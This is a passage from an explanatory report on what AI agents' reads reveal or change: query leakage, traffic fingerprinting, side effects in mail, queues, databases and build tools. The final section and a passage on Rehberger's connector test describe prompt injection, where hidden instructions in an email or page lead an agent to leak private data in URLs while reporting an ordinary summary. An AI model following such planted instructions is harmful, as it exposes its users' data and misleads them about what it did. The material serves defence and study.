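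None of these studies shows how well the methods would work on ordinary traffic. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from two Linux computers, whereas visitors to a real site use thousands of combinations of devices, and even a small rate of false alarms could mislabel many people. Agents also change quickly, and the researchers saw several behave differently within four months. A site may also recognise an agent without blocking it. In the same study, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence even though their visits remained recognisable.

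### Agents that identify themselves

Most agents don't identify themselves in a way that a site can check, so sites have to rely on detection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that seven published stable user-agent strings and IP ranges. Six looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

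The IETF is working on a standard for signing agents' web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft from September, proposes that an agent's provider publish its public keys at a web address and that the agent include this address and a signature in each request. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature, so it can recognise the same agent on later visits even if the IP address changes.

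A valid signature proves only that someone with the provider's key signed the part of the request it covers. According to the draft, the signature does not show who operates the agent or whether the request is authorised. It also does not show that a language model was involved, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026).

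The draft requires the signature to cover the website's name, but covering the page's address is optional. Somebody who intercepts a request with the minimum signature can reuse that signature for any page on the site until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. A signed log entry is therefore weak evidence that the agent opened a specific document, unless the signature covers that document's address.

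Signing also makes a notification more informative. The signature identifies a service, not the service's customer. But when an agent sends a signed request for the accounts department's personal invoice link, the printing firm learns from the link which customer it concerns and from the signature that the customer uses an agent.

Besides the website owner, Cloudflare also sees visits to the sites it serves, and it checks signatures on their behalf. In August 2025 it began to classify "signed agents" separately. *The age of agents* (Lee) names ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first group and describes a public directory that shows each agent's traffic patterns. The directory shows only totals, but Cloudflare has to process the individual visits to produce them.

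### How many visits come from agents

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure includes every kind of bot, though the report presents it as a milestone for agents. Of the requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52% were for AI training.

Agent traffic is growing fast from a small base. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the security firm HUMAN Security, traffic from agents that act on websites, for example by clicking links and filling in forms, grew 7,851% in a year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same study, adds that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total. Cloudflare found that a related category, pages that AI services fetch at a user's request, grew more than fifteenfold in 2025. In the same year,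 AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of requests for web pages.

A count of agent visits can include only those identified as coming from agents. If an agent uses its owner's browser and home connection and no one examines its behaviour, the site will probably count the visit as a person's.

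## What do an agent's searches reveal, and to whom?

A website's operator learns something about each agent that visits. A search company can also learn what the agent is trying to find out, because the search query describes it. The model usually writes the query, drawing on whatever is in its context, such as the user's request, emails it has read and notes from earlier conversations. An ordinary search can therefore disclose private information even when nobody has planted instructions to cause this. Query leakage is the disclosure of information through the wording or sequence of an agent's requests.

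### Where one query goes

Suppose the accounts department is still disputing the cost of a reprint when an employee asks the agent, "They printed our brochures in the wrong blue. Do we have to pay for the reprint?" The agent reads the emails, finds that a colleague approved a proof (a sample for the customer to check before printing), and searches the web for "customer approved proof wrong colour who pays for reprint". The employee never mentioned the proof. The model took that detail from the mailbox to improve the search.

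ChatGPT rewrites prompts in a similar way. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, "What are some good restaurants near me?" may become "top restaurants San Francisco" after ChatGPT estimates the user's location from the IP address. ChatGPT may also use saved memories, which are facts the user has shared earlier, such as being vegan. It can also draw on past chats, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*.

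Once the model has written the query, several parties may receive it or something derived from it:

1. The company that runs the model already has the query and everything the model used to write it, including the emails, unless the model runs on the user's own machine.
2. The operator of the search tool receives the query, usually with a key that identifies the paying customer.
3. The search provider receives the query from the tool's operator, with or without details of the user.
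4. If the search provider has no index of its own, it may forward the query to a larger engine that the user has never heard of.
5. Any website the agent then opens receives a request for a particular page, but usually not the search words.
6. Each of these parties may keep a log, and the agent's own runtime probably keeps one too.

Some of these parties receive less than others. OpenAI tells its Enterprise and Edu customers that the queries it shares with Microsoft's Bing come without account IDs, device IDs, session IDs or IP addresses. Bing still receives the words of each query, though, so removing these identifiers doesn't help much if the words identify the user. Tenable (2025), a security company, found that ChatGPT answers from the short extracts in the search results when it can, and opens the websites only when it needs more. So a site's operator may never learn of a search that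 listed its page.

Running the model locally removes only the first party from the list. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, a conference talk by Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026), gives the example of a home assistant that answers "What's the weather at my doctor's office?" by sending the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. Their early tests on a prototype suggested that most of its tool calls revealed personal or sensitive details in the request alone, though the talk's summary gives no figures.

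### How harmless queries add up

A single search rarely gives away a whole story. The agent in the reprint dispute might send these five within a minute:

| Search | By itself | After the searches above it |
|---|---|---|
| The printing firm's name and "reviews" | Somebody is considering the firm | |
| "brochure wrong shade of blue acceptable tolerance" | Somebody has a question about colour printing | The firm has probably done a disappointing job |
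| "customer approved proof who pays for reprint" | Somebody has a question about contracts | The customer approved the proof, so its case may be weak |
| "small claims court fee £4,200" | Somebody has a dispute over £4,200 | The customer may take the firm to court |
| "brochure printers near Leeds" | Somebody in Leeds wants brochures | The customer is looking for a replacement |

Only the first search names the firm, and none contains the word "dispute". But from the searches together, the search company can infer that a customer in Leeds is in a dispute with this printer over £4,200, is considering going to court, and has a weakness in its case that the printer could use.

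To see what the five searches reveal together, the search company has to work out that they belong to one customer. A shared key or IP address makes this easy. It's much harder if an AI company sends the searches from its own servers, mixed with millions of others, although five searches about brochure printing in one minute are still a clue.

Checking permissions call by call won't catch a leak that builds up over several searches, because each search is acceptable on its own. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that developers could filter a chatbot's answers, but an agent passes private details through queries and tool arguments long before there is an answer to filter. They list leakage through composition and leakage through inference across sessions as the two risks that existing controls cover least.

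### The prompts in Google Search Console

In September 2025, website owners began to find strange entries in Google Search Console, which shows them the Google searches their pages appeared in. The entries read like messages to a chatbot. Jason Packer, founder of the analytics firm Quantable, counted about 200 in one account, some of them very personal, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*. Each began with the address of a ChatGPT page on OpenAI's website.

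After weeks of trying to reproduce the problem, Packer and Slobodan Manić, a web consultant, concluded that a faulty version of ChatGPT's prompt box made the model search the web for nearly every prompt and attached the page's address to the query. According to TechSpot, Google split the address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt", and unrelated sites that ranked well for those words saw the whole query in their reports.

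OpenAI said that it knew about the problem and had fixed an error that briefly affected how it routed a small number of search queries. It did not directly confirm that the entries were users' prompts, say how many people the error affected, or say whether ChatGPT gets its results by scraping Google. Packer believes it does, because queries sent over a private connection would not appear in Search Console. The inference is reasonable, but Packer doesn't claim to be completely certain about the case.

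Despite these gaps, the case adds website owners to the list of recipients, because an owner could read the text of a search even though the agent had never opened the site. Affected users could not remove the entries, and most had no way to find out about them.

After OpenAI's statement, Packer suspected a failure in the step that turns a prompt into a few search terms. If he is right, that step had also been protecting users' privacy, though perhaps not by design. Rewriting a prompt can add private details, as in the reprint example, but it usually leaves out much more than it adds.

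### Data passed between connected tools

Many agents can search private sources as well as the web. A company can connect an agent to its mailbox, documents and project tracker, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to agents. The agent may use what it finds in one source to write a query for another.

In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested what an agent's searches reveal. He used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which works on a question for ten minutes or more without supervision. At the time, ChatGPT accepted a custom connector only if it offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". The agent could not delete or edit anything through such a connector, but it still had to send each connector a query. Rehberger built a connector that logged everything it received.

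He also quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches. In his tests, ChatGPT sent those searches to both Bing and Shopify. The product therefore passes data from one tool to another by design, even without an attack. In his demonstration, login credentials and other details from Linear, a project tracker, reached his own server. He had planted instructions to make this more likely, so the demonstration shows that data can leak this way but not how often an agent would leak it unprompted.

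In the invoice task, the agent might have access to the ledger and to an outside service that sells credit reports. If it asks the service whether the printing firm "can repay a disputed £4,200", it tells the service about a dispute recorded in the ledger, although the runtime logs only two reads.

Rehberger advises users to decide which sources an agent may use together, and to keep sensitive ones away from tools they don't trust. ChatGPT shows users which tools it called and what it sent them, but by the time they read the list, the company running the tool already has the data. Separating the sources also makes the agent less useful, because comparing the mailbox with outside records may be the reason for using it.

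### What the network can see

Encryption hides the text of a search from the internet provider but often leaves website names visible. A computer looks up each domain name before connecting, and the name may appear again as the connection starts.

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how much an observer could learn from the domain names an agent visits. They studied agents that run on the user's own machine and typically visit 70 to 140 domains to research a question. They ran the agents on public collections of search questions and recorded the domains. Then they showed a language model five example questions with their domain lists and asked it to guess the question behind a new list. Another model, GPT-4, scored how closely each guess matched the original question, from 0 to 1.

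For the agent that leaked most, the guesses scored 0.77 for having the same purpose, 0.735 for needing the same kind of source, and only 0.52 for matching the specific subject. The observer could usually tell, for instance, that somebody wanted to compare treatments using medical websites, but was often less sure which illness. The "over 73%" in the abstract therefore refers to the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, not to all of their content. Each test used only 20 questions, and on one collection the scores for purpose and source fell to around 0.6.

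The team also took 50 fictional people, each with 32 traits, from an existing dataset and had a model write a week of questions for them. The team then tried to infer the traits from the domains. For most of the 50, 12 to 14 traits scored above 0.7, and for some, up to 19 did. Health insurance scored 0.98 and military service 0.90, but an observer could do well on those by always guessing the most common answer. The model wrote the questions to reflect some of each person's traits, so real users might reveal less.

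If the agent runs in a company's cloud, the user's internet provider sees only encrypted traffic to and from that company. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, found recognisable patterns even in this traffic. A web search produces one burst of data while the agent retrieves pages and another while it writes a summary. Generating an image produces a short description, a pause and then a large burst.

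Researchers trained a classifier to recognise 50 agents, most of them specialised, from the number and size of network packets over time. It reached an F1 score of 0.866 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of guesses that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). The conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's most distinctive function.

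The choice of agents can then suggest a person's job. Somebody who often uses a medical literature agent, for example, may work in medical research. The team sorted occupations into 12 groups and used its method to pick three for each user. For simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, the three included the right group 73.9% of the time. Across all occupations, the figure was 58.9%. It was 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on the agents they preferred to use. Picking three groups at random would succeed 25% of the time.

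Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on a new set of agents in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. The method from Jeong's team scored 0.73 on single questions but 0.08 on questions from longer conversations, and the one from Zhang's team scored 0.43 and 0.16. The exact figures need some caution because Liang and colleagues adapted both methods themselves and were comparing them with their own. Still, the drop suggests that guessing from network traffic is less reliable when people ask a series of related questions, as they often do.

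### What a website can learn from the agent's choices

A website's operator can see which pages the agent opens. If the agent picks pages to suit its task, each choice is evidence about the task. The printing firm's site might have separate pages on prices, reprints, approved proofs and complaints. An agent that opens the last three in a row gives the firm a fair idea of the customer's position, particularly if it arrived through the customer's personal invoice link.

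Liang and colleagues built a system to exploit this. The observer plants a link, such as "For additional references, see...", on an ordinary page that the agent is likely to read. The link leads to a site that the observer runs, which offers a few links on different subjects. The agent opens the one that fits its task, and each page it opens divides the subject further. In their example, an agent researching why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The site contains no instructions to disclose private information, and the text of the agent's requests contains none.

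A choice among *k* links can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of information. Four links give at most 2 bits, so four rounds of four links could in principle distinguish 4⁴ = 256 subjects. In practice, agents don't always choose as expected. The observer inferred the agent's need correctly 93.8% of the time with four clearly different links, but 50% of the time with sixteen, which is why the system uses several rounds with few links instead of one round with many.

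The team tested four agents, each with three language models, on 500 StackExchange forum questions and 378 conversation turns from 26 user profiles. When the agent followed the links far enough to leave a usable trail, the system recovered the main concepts of the forum questions with an average F1 of 0.89 and facts about the users with an F1 of 0.80. About 6% of attempts on forum questions and 17% on conversations left no such trail.

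To check that the information came from the agent's choices, the researchers replaced those choices with random ones for one agent and model. The score fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the system was not just making plausible guesses about what people tend to ask.

The study shows what an observer could learn in good conditions, which a real observer might not have. The agents worked on a stored copy of part of the web, and the researchers put their link on 2,600 pages that agents had visited early in trial runs. A real observer would have to get links onto pages that agents will read, without knowing in advance which pages those are. A popular reference site wouldn't need to plant links, since agents already visit it and choose among the links it has.

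### Saying less in the query

The simplest remedy is to remove details that the recipient doesn't need. Shabista and colleagues have built a program that intercepts an agent's outgoing requests and makes them more general. To check the weather at the doctor's office, for example, an agent could send the name of the town instead of the exact coordinates and get almost as good a forecast. They aim to greatly reduce leakage with little loss of usefulness, but have published no results showing whether they succeed.

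Other queries become much less useful when the agent leaves out details. If the accounts department's agent searches for "printing contract law" instead of asking who pays when a customer has approved the proof, it will get pages that don't settle the question. To check whether the printing firm exists, it has to send the firm's name. Lahjouji and Colaco regard this as a trade-off that developers have to keep managing, because the more an agent withholds, the less useful its answers become.

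Generalising also leaves the agent's choice of websites exposed. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced protection. It labels private data and restricts where that data may go. Liang and colleagues tested one such system, Fides, and three other defences, none of which lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03. A request for a public page contains no labelled data, even if the agent chose the page because of something private. A stricter system could treat the choice itself as private, but it would then have to block most of the agent's research.

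### Visiting fewer sites, or more

An agent can also give the network less to observe by visiting fewer websites. Jeong and colleagues limited the share of domains and had a language model rate the resulting reports for usefulness:

| Share of domains | Rating of the report | Score for guessing the purpose | Score for guessing the kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.55 | 0.770 | 0.735 |
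| 40% | 8.50 | 0.765 | 0.700 |
| 10% | 8.54 | 0.610 | 0.555 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 0.530 | 0.455 |
| 2% | 7.65 | 0.345 | 0.410 |

Cutting the domains by more than half barely helped, because the remaining names still revealed the subject. With only 10% of the domains left, the guesses were clearly worse and the report's rating had hardly changed. This looks like a good tradeoff, although a language model's rating may not reflect everything that a shorter list of sources leaves out. The observer still scored 0.345 with 2% of the domains, which is only one or two names, so some of the higher scores may come from guesses vague enough to suit many questions.

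The team also tried decoys, which are invented questions that the agent researches alongside the real one. One decoy reduced the purpose score from 0.77 to 0.61, and five reduced it to 0.565. Decoys need not make the answer worse, since the user receives only the real report, but five decoys require roughly six times as much research and put more load on other people's websites.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that only full network-level protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity system, is robust. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another company's servers, which hides the domains from the internet provider. The VPN company may see them instead, and the researchers include VPN providers among the possible observers.

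To hide the agent's choices, Liang and colleagues propose software that downloads every resource linked from a page and lets the agent choose among the local copies. When the agent needs something new, the software mixes that request with others. This cut the observer's F1 score on forum questions from 0.89 to 0.39. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29, so the observer still identified the right concepts along with a larger number of wrong ones. The software fetched 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages and used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens, the units in which language models process text.

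Software that opens every link on a page to keep the agent's interests private could do real damage if some of those links delete things or work only once. Google Web Accelerator also opened every link on a page. It would be safer to restrict such software to public pages and fetch them without the user's login.

### Searching without telling the server

The company can keep its own copy of information that changes slowly and search that. With a local index of contract law or registered companies, the agent could research the reprint dispute without sending those questions outside. The collection's publisher would learn only that somebody had downloaded it. The answers can be no better or more recent than the collection, so an old copy would be a bad place to check a supplier's bank details.

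Private information retrieval is a cryptographic method for fetching one record from a database without the server learning which one. The simplest version uses two servers, run by different organisations, that hold the same records. Suppose the agent wants record 3 out of four:

1. The agent picks a random set of records, say 1 and 4, and asks server A for their combination. The server combines them with XOR, an operation that cancels out when applied twice to the same data.
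2. The agent adds record 3 to the set (or removes it, if it was already there) and asks server B for the combination of 1, 3 and 4.
3. The agent combines the two replies. Records 1 and 4 cancel out, since (r₁ ⊕ r₄) ⊕ (r₁ ⊕ r₃ ⊕ r₄) = r₃.

Each server sees only a request for a random set of records, which would look the same whichever record the agent wanted. If the servers compare requests, they can immediately identify that record. Other versions need only one server but rely on cryptography that takes more computation.

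The agent gets the exact record, so the answer is just as good, but in this version each server must read about half of the database for every lookup. The agent also has to know which record it wants, so the method is practical for looking up the printing firm in a register by its number. It is poorly suited to searching the open web for who pays for a reprint, because the search engine has to interpret the question to rank the pages.

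## Which mailboxes, queues, databases and commands change when they are read?

Agents do much of their reading in their own company's systems, where the main risk is changing something that colleagues and other programs rely on. One word in a command can determine whether a read makes such a change. The tool's developer chooses that word, and the agent usually doesn't see it.

### Mailboxes

Many mail programs fetch messages through IMAP, the Internet Message Access Protocol. The server keeps flags for each message, including \Seen, which marks it as read. Under the IETF's *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)* (RFC 9051), fetching a message with BODY[] sets \Seen, while fetching it with BODY.PEEK[] returns the same text without changing the flag.

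The rule applies even if the program fetches only part of a message. A developer who wants a list of senders and dates might request BODY[HEADER.FIELDS (DATE FROM)], which would mark every listed message as read. Requesting ENVELOPE returns the sender and date without setting the flag. BODY without brackets is easy to confuse with the bracketed form, but it returns only an outline of the message's parts and changes nothing.

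Suppose three people in the accounts department share a mailbox. While looking for the printing firm's invoice, the agent opens twelve unread messages, including a final demand from the landlord. The server should notify other connected programs when a message is marked as read, so all twelve soon appear as read on everybody's screen. A colleague who checks only the unread messages will miss the landlord's demand.

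The server should include the new flags in its reply to the fetch, so the tool can tell which messages to mark as unread again. But if a colleague opens one of those messages in the meantime, marking it as unread also erases the sign that she has read it.

Mail programs differ in the command they use to fetch messages. Microsoft documents that Outlook does not use the plain BODY[] form. Di Rocco (2019) reported in a mailing list message, *Fetching emails via imap without setting the "\Seen" flag (BODY.PEEK)*, that the command-line program curl always used that form when he fetched email. This is one user's report, and curl may behave differently now. Developers can avoid depending on these details by opening the mailbox with the EXAMINE command, which makes it read-only for the session.

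### Message queues

A message queue is a waiting list through which programs pass work to one another. The company might put each incoming invoice in a queue, from which several programs, called consumers, take invoices to process. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, the documentation for Amazon's queue service, this happens when a consumer receives a message:

1. The message stays in the queue, but the service hides it from other consumers. The hiding time, or visibility timeout, is 30 seconds by default and can be as long as 12 hours.
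2. The consumer processes the message and then deletes it.
3. If the consumer crashes or never deletes the message, it reappears when the time runs out, and any consumer can receive it.

SQS hides a received message so that two programs are unlikely to process the same invoice, and brings it back so that a crash doesn't lose it. But SQS has no command for looking at a message without receiving it, so an agent that only wants to read an invoice temporarily hides it from the programs that are supposed to pay it.

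Some queues preserve the order of related messages. If the company groups invoices by supplier in such a queue, receiving one invoice from the printing firm holds back that firm's later invoices until the first reappears in the queue or a consumer deletes it.

The company can also set up a dead-letter queue, which collects messages that have failed several times. SQS counts how often consumers have received a message, including when they only looked at it. If the limit is three and the agent reads the queue every morning without deleting anything, SQS will soon move a valid invoice to the dead-letter queue.

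A newer edition of AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* adds that some AWS software development kits can delete messages automatically after processing. A "read_invoice" tool built on one of these kits could remove each invoice it reads.

### One hundred invoices and a crash

Suppose the queue has a visibility timeout of 30 minutes and holds 100 invoices worth £50,000. A manager asks the agent how many invoices are waiting and what they add up to. The agent receives all 100, but its runtime crashes before the agent finishes adding them up. The runtime then restores a checkpoint from before the first request.

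| Time | What happens | What the agent receives | What other workers could receive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads the queue | 100 invoices | None |
| 9:05 | The runtime crashes | | None |
| 9:08 | 12 new invoices arrive, worth £6,000 | | 12 |
| 9:10 | The agent restarts and reads the queue again | 12 invoices | None |
| 9:15 | The payment program checks the queue | | None |
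| 9:30 | The first 100 invoices reappear | | 100 |
| 9:40 | The other 12 reappear | | 112 |

The restarted agent tells the manager that 12 invoices worth £6,000 are waiting. This matches everything the agent can see, but the queue holds 112 invoices worth £56,000. The payment program finds the queue empty at 9:15, and if it runs only once a day, it will pay all 112 invoices a day late.

Setting the hidden invoices' timeout to zero would make them available again. The code sample in AWS's *Setting Visibility Timeout in Amazon SQS* identifies each message by its receipt handle, a code that arrives with the message. The restored checkpoint contains none of these codes, so the agent has to wait for the timeout to expire. If the runtime had saved each invoice and its code on arrival, as Elnozahy and colleagues' rule for input requires, the agent could have finished the sum and released the invoices.

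With a shorter timeout, the agent may count some invoices twice unless it compares message IDs. At the default of 30 seconds, the first invoices may reappear while the agent is still receiving the rest. The agent should compare IDs even with a longer timeout, because AWS does not guarantee that a standard queue will deliver a message only once during the timeout.

Choosing the right timeout is difficult for an agent because it may need three seconds to read an invoice or an hour if it has to wait for a person's approval. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a ten-second job with a 15-minute timeout, which causes a long wait if the job fails. For jobs of unpredictable length, AWS advises starting with a short timeout, such as two minutes, and extending it while the work continues. A tool that only looks at messages could instead ask for a few seconds,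 because the setting in AWS's *visibilityTimeout* lets a consumer choose how long a message stays hidden in each request.

The agent didn't need to receive any messages to answer the first half of the manager's question, because SQS can report the approximate number of messages in a queue, with a separate figure for hidden ones. But the agent has to read the invoices to add up the amounts.

### What a SELECT can change

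In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the SELECT command retrieves data but can also call functions that write it, although programmers tend to think of SELECT as a pure read. For example, if the ledger has a function called "get_invoice" that also records when somebody last viewed the invoice, the agent changes the ledger by calling it.

PostgreSQL's built-in function nextval works much like Meyer's getint. It advances a sequence, a counter that a company might use for payment references, and returns the new number. Suppose the last reference was 5000 and the agent wants to look it up. It first tries currval, but gets an error because currval only works after nextval has been called in the same session. It then tries nextval, which returns 5001.

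If the runtime now rolls back the transaction (a group of commands that the database accepts or cancels together), the counter does not go back. The next payment is numbered 5002, and an auditor may ask about the missing 5001. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, the database doesn't reuse the number because transactions would otherwise have to wait for each other. The agent could have avoided the gap by reading the sequence's last_value column.

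The PostgreSQL documentation also advises committing the transaction before using such a number outside the database, which is the output commit rule applied to a counter. Otherwise, the counter may return to its old value after a crash. If the agent has already emailed reference 5001 to the printing firm, a different payment could then receive the same reference.

### Locks

Even a plain SELECT takes a lock on each table it reads. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* describes this as the weakest kind of table lock. Others can still read the table and add rows, but the lock blocks DROP TABLE and many forms of ALTER TABLE until it is released.

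A query's lock on a table normally lasts until the transaction ends, which can be long after the query finishes. Suppose an agent opens a transaction at 10:00, runs a two-second query on the ledger, and then asks an employee a question. At 10:15, a developer tries to add a column to the ledger. The employee doesn't answer until 11:00, so the developer's command has to wait 45 minutes. Later queries on the table queue behind that command, which can stop the whole department from using the ledger. PostgreSQL's documentation advises against keeping transactions open while waiting for user input, but an agent that needs approvals will regularly keep them open unless its runtime closes them first.

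Adding FOR UPDATE to a SELECT locks the rows it returns. Other transactions can still read those rows with an ordinary SELECT, but they can't change or delete them until the agent's transaction ends. Marking the rows as locked also causes writes to disk.

Applications can also create advisory locks and decide what each one means. For example, a payment program might lock the number 1182 while it works on invoice 1182. A SELECT can take such a lock by calling a function, and a session-level lock survives a rollback. PostgreSQL's documentation warns about combining this function with a row limit, because the database may call the function on extra rows before it applies the limit. The session then holds locks for rows the program never received, and the program won't release them until the session ends.

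### What a read-only transaction blocks

A developer can declare a PostgreSQL transaction READ ONLY. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that this blocks:

- INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM, except on temporary tables
- all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands
- COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE
- EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE, if the command they would run is one of the others

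EXPLAIN ANALYZE reports how long a command takes by running it, though it looks like an inspection command. Without the read-only setting, an agent checking how long it would take to delete old invoices could delete them.

PostgreSQL describes its read-only transaction setting as "a high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk. Some of the remaining writes are harmless, such as temporary files for sorting a large result, but others can affect people or other systems. A read-only transaction can use NOTIFY to send a signal to other programs connected to the database, and one of them might respond by starting a payment run. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, a query can still write to another database through the dblink add-on, or call a function that acts outside the database.

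That page concerns standby servers, which are continuously updated copies of a main database. A standby is somewhat stricter than a read-only transaction on the main server:

| Action | Read-only transaction on the main server | Standby server |
|---|---|---|
| Change an ordinary table | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write to an existing temporary table | Allowed | Blocked |
| Advance an ordinary sequence | Blocked | Blocked |
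| Send a signal with NOTIFY | Allowed | Blocked |
| Take an advisory lock | Allowed | Allowed, but only on the standby |
| Write to another database through dblink | Possible | Possible |

The PostgreSQL manual was once wrong about the behavior in the third row. It said read-only transactions could update sequences, but Ishii (2017) showed that nextval failed with an error when he tried it in a read-only transaction. Michael (2017) replied that this correction was incomplete because temporary sequences can still change. The newer version of the page no longer mentions sequences in that sentence.

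A standby also protects the main server from most of the agent's locks, but its data arrives with a delay. If a colleague has just paid the printing firm, the agent may not find the payment and may conclude that the invoice is still open. A long query can also delay updates to the standby, so that other people who use it see old data, or the standby may cancel the query to catch up. An administrator can avoid some of these cancellations with a setting that delays cleanup on the main server, but this can leave the main server's tables larger than necessary.

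An administrator can make the read-only setting the default, but a client that writes its own SQL can override it for a single transaction. Security researchers have reported database tools advertised as read-only that still let a specially written query make changes. A separate database account that can read only certain tables gives stronger protection. The administrator should also check which functions the account may call, since PostgreSQL lets every account call a new function unless somebody removes that permission.

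### Queries that cost money or use up a quota

Some cloud databases charge for the amount of data a query scans, whatever the size of the answer, so a small change in wording can multiply the price. Suppose the company keeps two terabytes of payments in a database that charges $6 per terabyte scanned, and the agent asks for every column of ten payments. If the database has to scan the whole table to find them, the query costs $12. Adding "LIMIT 10" often doesn't help, because it reduces the number of rows returned but not necessarily the amount of data scanned.

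If the database stores each month separately and the agent asks for a single month, the scan shrinks to about 17 gigabytes and costs roughly 10 cents. Asking for fewer columns can reduce the cost further. Agents often try several versions of a query before they get a useful answer, and eight attempts at the full scan would cost $96. The runtime can limit this spending if the service offers a cost estimate before each query runs or a maximum charge per query, as Google's BigQuery does.

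A quota limits how much a customer can use in a given period, and several programs often share one. Suppose the company's accounting service accepts 5,000 requests a day. The agent checks 2,400 old invoices with two requests each, leaving 200 for everyone else. When the payroll program needs 300 that afternoon, the service refuses the last 100. The agent's log shows 4,800 successful reads, and discarding their results doesn't restore the quota.

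Consumers of an SQS standard queue share a limit of about 120,000 messages that have been received but not deleted. If an agent received 200 messages a minute from a queue with a 12-hour timeout and deleted none, it would reach this limit after ten hours. According to AWS, a consumer using short polling, which returns an answer right away, would then get an error. A consumer using long polling, which waits for messages to arrive, would get no error and no new messages, as if the queue were empty.

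PostgreSQL keeps its locks in a fixed amount of shared memory. If advisory locks fill that memory, the server can't grant any locks, so other users' queries fail too. An IMAP request for an attachment's decoded size can also burden the server, because some servers decode the whole attachment each time to measure it.

### Commands that inspect local files

Agents that write software do much of their reading with commands on the local computer. Runtimes often approve commands such as "git status" automatically because they seem only to report information. But when "git status" runs, Git, a program that tracks changes to files, may also update an index file that records what it has already checked. The update doesn't change the user's work, but it needs a brief lock that can make another Git command fail. Git's --no-optional-locks option skips such updates.

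Other inspection commands run code from the project. To list a project's tests, pytest, a testing program for Python, has to load the test files, which runs any code outside their functions. If one file connects to the company's database when it loads, listing the tests also makes that connection. Python may also save a compiled copy of the code it loads.

The same thing happens with tools whose settings are programs. Gradle, which builds software, runs the project's build scripts even when a user only asks for a list of tasks. GNU Make, another build tool, has an option, -n, that prints commands instead of running them, but Make still runs some that the project's author has marked as exceptions. The safety of these commands therefore depends on the project as well as the command, and an agent may be inspecting a project because nobody has checked it yet.

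Restoring the agent's working copy removes any cache that a command wrote there, but not a cache in the user's home directory that other projects share. Running the command in an isolated copy without network access keeps it from changing the shared cache and stops build scripts from contacting other machines, although some tools need the network to work out what the project contains.

The table lists quieter ways to do the same reading:

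| System | Hidden effect | Quieter alternative |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP mailbox | Marks messages as read | Fetch with BODY.PEEK, or open the mailbox with EXAMINE |
| Amazon SQS queue | Hides messages and counts each look as an attempt | Ask for the approximate count, or request a short hiding time |
| PostgreSQL sequence | Uses up a number | Read last_value |
| PostgreSQL table | Keeps a lock until the transaction ends | End the transaction before waiting for a person, and avoid FOR UPDATE |
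| PostgreSQL function | May write data or act outside the database | Use a read-only transaction and an account that can call only approved functions |
| Database that charges by data scanned | Costs money on every attempt | Estimate the cost first, select fewer columns and dates, and set a maximum charge |
| Service with a shared quota | Leaves fewer requests for other programs | Give the agent its own smaller quota |
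| Git status | Updates the index file and briefly locks it | Use --no-optional-locks |
| Build and test tools | Run code from the project | Read the files as text, or run the tool in an isolated copy without network access |

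## How can a read be used to send private data out?

Most of the leaks and changes described so far happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause a leak on purpose by getting an agent to put private data into a request that looks like an ordinary read.

### A URL is also a message

When an agent opens a web page, the site's owner receives the whole URL, including the part after the site's name. That part usually identifies a page or a search, but it can contain any text. If the accounts department's agent requested an address ending in "note=disputing-4200", the site's owner could read those words in the server's log, even if no such page existed. An agent that may open any URL can therefore send a short message to anyone who runs a website, even if it has no permission to send email or submit forms.

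An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in content that an agent reads in order to make it follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the content of web pages as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts department an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions:

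1. The agent reads the email while looking for the printing firm's invoice.
2. The model takes the hidden text to be part of its task.
3. The agent requests a page on the fraudster's website, with details from the mailbox or ledger in the URL.
4. The fraudster reads the details in the website's log.
5. The agent gives the employee an ordinary summary of the invoices.

The runtime's log shows only reads. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a "confused deputy", an old type of security flaw in which someone who lacks permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them.

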